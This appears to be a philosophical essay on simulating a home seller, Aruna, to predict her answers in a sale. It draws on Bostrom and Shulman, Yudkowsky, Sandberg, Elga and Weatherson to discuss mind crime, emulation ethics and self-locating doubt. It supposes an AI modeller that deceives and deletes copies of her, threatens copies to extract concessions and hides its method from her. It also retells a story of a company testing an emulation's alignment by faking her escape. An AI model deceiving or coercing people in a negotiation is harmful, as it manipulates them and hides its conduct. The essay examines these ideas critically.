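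Critics of Searle's Chinese room replied that the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man inside it doesn't. Searle's example of a simulated storm, which gets nothing wet, is less decisive than it looks, because a simulated calculation is a real calculation. The two sides disagree about whether a simulated feeling would be real, as a simulated calculation is, or unreal, as simulated rain is.

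According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, whether a model of a brain is conscious depends on the hardware running it. On this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its physical parts affect one another as a unified whole. An ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness, even while running a perfect emulation, because its parts have too few connections of the right kind. A machine physically wired like a brain might have a great deal.

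| View | Table of replies | Emulation on an ordinary computer | Emulation on hardware wired like a brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionalism | Not conscious | Conscious | Conscious |
| Searle | Not conscious | Not conscious | Only if it has the brain's causal powers |
| Integrated information theory | Not conscious | Hardly or not at all | Possibly conscious |

Bostrom and Shulman side with the functionalists. They think a theory of consciousness should help explain why people have the concept and talk about it. They reject integrated information theory because it lets consciousness vary independently of what a mind does. An emulation of Aruna on an ordinary computer would insist that she was conscious, for the same reasons Aruna gives. If integrated information theory is right, those reasons have no bearing on whether the claim is true.

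A modeller that isn't sure whether functionalism is true can't spread the risk of mistreating people by running more copies. Suppose it gives functionalism a 50% chance, and each run would mistreat a person if functionalism is true. A thousand runs would then have a 50% chance of mistreating a thousand people and a 50% chance of mistreating nobody.

### Mind crime and a test for nonpersons

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014) for the harm that an AI might do to conscious beings inside its own processes, even if it affects nothing outside its computer. An AI could create such beings unintentionally, just by trying to predict people accurately. Yudkowsky had already worried in *Nonperson Predicates* about an AI that tests trillions of hypotheses about the humans around it, where some of those hypotheses are themselves people who "die when they are disproven".

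His proposed safeguard was a test that the AI would apply to a computation before running it. The test would return either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It could return "don't know" for any number of computations that aren't people, as long as it never cleared one that is. Such a test would be easier to design than a full theory of consciousness because it wouldn't have to classify every computation. The AI could also have several tests and run any computation that at least one of them cleared.

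A test that returned "don't know" for everything would meet the condition but be useless. To help the modeller, a test has to clear a model that can predict Aruna in conversation. A simple test could clear the table of 12,060 replies, but Yudkowsky admitted that he had no test that did anything difficult.

One reader of the post asked why the designers couldn't leave the problem to a well-meaning AI. The reply was that the AI would need to understand consciousness without simulating anything conscious in the process. LessWrong's entry adds that asking an AI what humans would conclude after thinking about personhood for a thousand years is especially risky, because the AI might answer by simulating those humans. Another reader suggested that personhood comes in degrees. If so, someone must also decide how much of a person the modeller may create and delete to negotiate a house sale.

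### A thousand ultimatums

Suppose the modeller tries a thousand offers on an emulation, starting each time from the same saved state, and each run lasts ten minutes by the emulation's own sense of time. If the emulation is conscious, the runs add up to almost a week of experience. Bostrom and Shulman hold that running the same program twice produces twice as much experience, and that running it faster doesn't reduce the amount. On their view, the total would be the same even if the modeller finished every run within a few seconds.

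Over the week, a thousand simulated people each believe that a buyer has made them a final offer. Each one considers it, answers and disappears, so nobody lives through the whole week. None of them receives the money or keeps a house, whatever they answer.

The modeller could often manage with far fewer runs. If Aruna accepts every price above her minimum and refuses every price below it, the modeller can start in the middle of the 201 possible prices and halve the remaining range with each answer, so eight runs are enough. Messages have no such order, so the modeller has to test each one. When it was splitting $10 with her, testing 1,000 messages instead of 100 gained it about 22 cents, and doing so with an emulation would create 900 more people.

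How bad it is to delete the copies depends partly on whether a copy of Aruna is still Aruna. If it is, deleting one may only make her lose the memory of ten minutes, as some sedatives do. If each copy is a separate person, that person existed only for the length of a sales pitch.

On either view, the copies have claims of their own. Bostrom and Shulman write that if an AI is capable of informed consent, nobody should use it for work without that consent. But a copy that knows the offer isn't real may answer differently from Aruna, so getting its informed consent would spoil the forecast. The modeller might instead ask Aruna before the scan whether she would accept being unable to tell a test from the real sale. People in drug trials similarly agree not to know whether they are taking a placebo. Each copy would then remember agreeing, although it could still change its mind. The modeller would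 have to bargain with Aruna for this agreement, and she could reasonably ask for a share of whatever the tests earned.

### Sandberg's rule and the case of Emma

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of Brain Emulations* (2014) proposes that, until there is good evidence otherwise, researchers should assume an emulation could have any mental property the original has, and treat it accordingly. An experiment that would be cruel to a mouse would therefore also be wrong to run on an emulated mouse. Researchers could even improve on ordinary laboratories, for example by giving the emulation simulated painkillers with no side effects. Sandberg also stressed how vulnerable human emulations would be, because anyone with access to the computer could copy, change or erase them. Under his rule, the modeller may not make an emulation of Aruna an offer that the modeller wouldn't be willing to make to Aruna.

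Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine what could happen if a company didn't follow such a rule. In their story, set in 2080, OpenMind builds an emulation, Emma, from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. To make sure her goals are safe for humanity, the company lets her think she has escaped and watches what she does. If she chooses badly, it erases her memory, adjusts her mind and tries again. It also resets her whenever she tires, and finds that she does office work best when she believes she has just had a nap after a pleasant holiday. Before the public can use her, she experiences about ten million years of this in just under two years of ordinary time.

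Bradley and Saad count ten wrongs in OpenMind's treatment of Emma. It creates her for its own use, destroys copies of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. They add that Emma's mind may be unusual enough for her to suffer harms that no human could imagine. They claim that making such a system safe could easily involve all this, not that it has to.

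A modeller that only tests offers has no reason to brainwash or stunt its copies, because an altered copy would no longer predict Aruna. But it still creates them for its own purposes, confines them, watches them, lies to them about the sale and deletes them. It also has less excuse than OpenMind, which can claim to be protecting humanity from a catastrophe. Bradley and Saad don't accept even that as a general defence, because many of the deleted Emmas were too confused to threaten anyone and OpenMind had created the danger itself.

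OpenMind could try to compensate Emma for the harm by giving her a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad respond with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's example that having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. Compensation also has to reach the right person. If the modeller feels bad about its thousand copies and pays Aruna an extra £5,000, the money goes to someone who wasn't in the tests.

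Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. The modeller could likewise store its copies and one day give each a pleasant life. That would be better than deleting them, but the modeller could be taking on a large obligation to save a few thousand pounds on a house.

Since neither the moral theory nor the science is settled, the modeller could avoid creating models whose moral status is in doubt. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, recommend not making an AI if it is unclear whether it deserves the same moral consideration as a human. People who treat such machines as equals might let five humans die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, while people who don't might be keeping slaves. Schwitzgebel and Garza accept that their policy could be very restrictive,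 and defend it partly by arguing that nothing terrible is likely to happen if people don't build the machines. It is even clearer that nothing terrible will happen if the modeller doesn't model Aruna, because it can telephone her and ask what she wants for the house. Doubt about the model's moral status therefore gives the modeller a reason to bargain with her that doesn't depend on what it might learn from her.

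### Dr. Evil's duplicate

If Aruna knows how the modeller works, she may wonder whether she is the person selling the house or one of the copies. Elga examines this kind of doubt in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*. Dr. Evil is about to destroy the Earth from an impregnable base on the moon when he receives a message from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. It has built a duplicate of him in a replica of the base, and the duplicate is reading the same message. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the force will treat the duplicate well. Otherwise it will torture him.

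Dr. Evil and the duplicate both remember growing up as Dr. Evil, so Elga argues that Dr. Evil should think he is equally likely to be either one, and should surrender. The general principle is that if a person is sure that several people in her world are in a state she can't distinguish from her own, she should give each an equal chance of being her. The principle only compares people within the same possible world, so it doesn't require anyone to take seriously the idea that the whole world is an illusion. So if Aruna thinks there is just a 1% chance that the modeller has copied her, the principle alone doesn't make her likely to be a copy.

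Elga supports the equal split with a thought experiment. Researchers duplicate a man named Al while he sleeps and toss a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Only Al wakes if it lands heads, and only the duplicate wakes if it lands tails. Elga argues that whoever wakes has learned nothing about the coin, so he should still give heads a 10% chance. If he trusted his memory and concluded that he was Al, he would be wrong nine times out of ten.

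Now suppose that both wake, and let $a$ be the probability that Al should give to being Al. If someone then tells him that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, he knows just what the lone waker knows. His probability for heads should again be 10%, so

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9(1-a)} = 0.1,$$

and the only solution is $a = 0.5$.

Some critics call this circular, because the claim that Al has learned nothing already assumes the equal split. If he were 90% sure of being Al, the same formula would give heads a 50% chance, and he would have learned a lot about the coin just by waking up.

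In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, Weatherson objects that the principle turns ignorance into a precise probability. He compares Al with Jane, who knows that her neighbour Mack bets on a six-horse race by rolling a die. She gives each number a one-in-six chance. Then she hears Mack celebrating, so the number he rolled must be the winning horse's. Since she knows nothing about the horses, she may no longer have a precise probability for each number. Similarly, Al's 10% for heads may become imprecise once heads is tied to who he is. Weatherson would let Al treat the two possibilities alike without giving either a precise probability, for instance by giving each a range from 20% to 80%.

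He also points out that some philosophers think a person's evidence depends on what she actually knows. On their view, the real Aruna's evidence could include the fact that she is standing in her kitchen, even if a copy would feel just as sure. His other main objection is that if there were infinitely many duplicates, equal probabilities for all of them would each have to be zero, yet the person is certain to be one of them. This is a problem for the principle in general, but a modeller with a finite computer won't cause it.

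### Whether the doubt makes Aruna give in

Suppose Aruna accepts Elga's principle and knows that the modeller has put the same final offer to a thousand copies of her, perhaps to see how often chance changes the answer. When she hears the offer, the probability that she is the original is 1 in 1,001. Suppose instead that each copy heard a different offer, and one heard £51,000. If Aruna hears £51,000, she is either that copy or the original. The chance that she is a copy is still at least one half, because the original hears that figure only if the modeller chose it for the real sale.

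If the modeller makes no threats, this doubt can make her firmer. Suppose that it tests rising prices and makes its real offer at the first price a copy accepts, and that any copy offered more than £51,000 would hold out for £65,000. If Aruna is a copy, refusing £51,000 raises the real price by £14,000. If she is the original, refusing loses her the £1,000 she would have gained by selling. With a probability $s$ of being a copy, she does better to refuse when

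$$14{,}000s > 1{,}000(1-s),$$

or when $s$ is more than one fifteenth. Some of the firmness that a bargainer would otherwise need a contract or a bad temper to achieve comes from the modeller's own method. This assumes that a copy cares what happens to the original. A copy that cared only about itself would have no stake in the answer, and might say anything.

Threats have the opposite effect on a selfish copy. Suppose the original would get £65,000 by holding out, but the modeller offers £50,001 and announces that it will hurt any copy that refuses. If Aruna refuses, she has a 1,000 in 1,001 chance of being hurt. If she accepts, she has a 1 in 1,001 chance of losing about £15,000. If she cares only about herself, she should accept if avoiding the pain is worth more than £15 to her. If she cares about the original's money whichever of them she is, avoiding the pain has to be worth more than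 about £15,000.

Dr. Evil could have protected himself in advance by filling his base with hundreds of brains in the same state as his own and arranging to torture any that surrendered. The defence force could then make thousands, and he could make millions. Elga admits he is uncomfortable with the thought that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race". Aruna couldn't enter such a race, because only the modeller can copy her.

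But she also has less reason than Dr. Evil to believe the threat. The defence force never lies, whereas she can't check whether the modeller has made any copies, and the modeller gains nothing by hurting them once they have answered. If she would refuse anyway, the modeller can foresee that and has no reason to make the threat. Weatherson's vaguer probabilities might leave her unsure what she ought to do, but the modeller only needs to know what she will do, and its copies would be just as unsure.

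The modeller can keep Aruna and her copies from wondering whether they are real by hiding its method from all of them. This adds a deception to the sale, and the forecasts are reliable only while the method stays secret. If Aruna reads about it in a newspaper on the morning of the sale, the modeller's thousand answers will have come from copies that never wondered whether they were real, as she now might.
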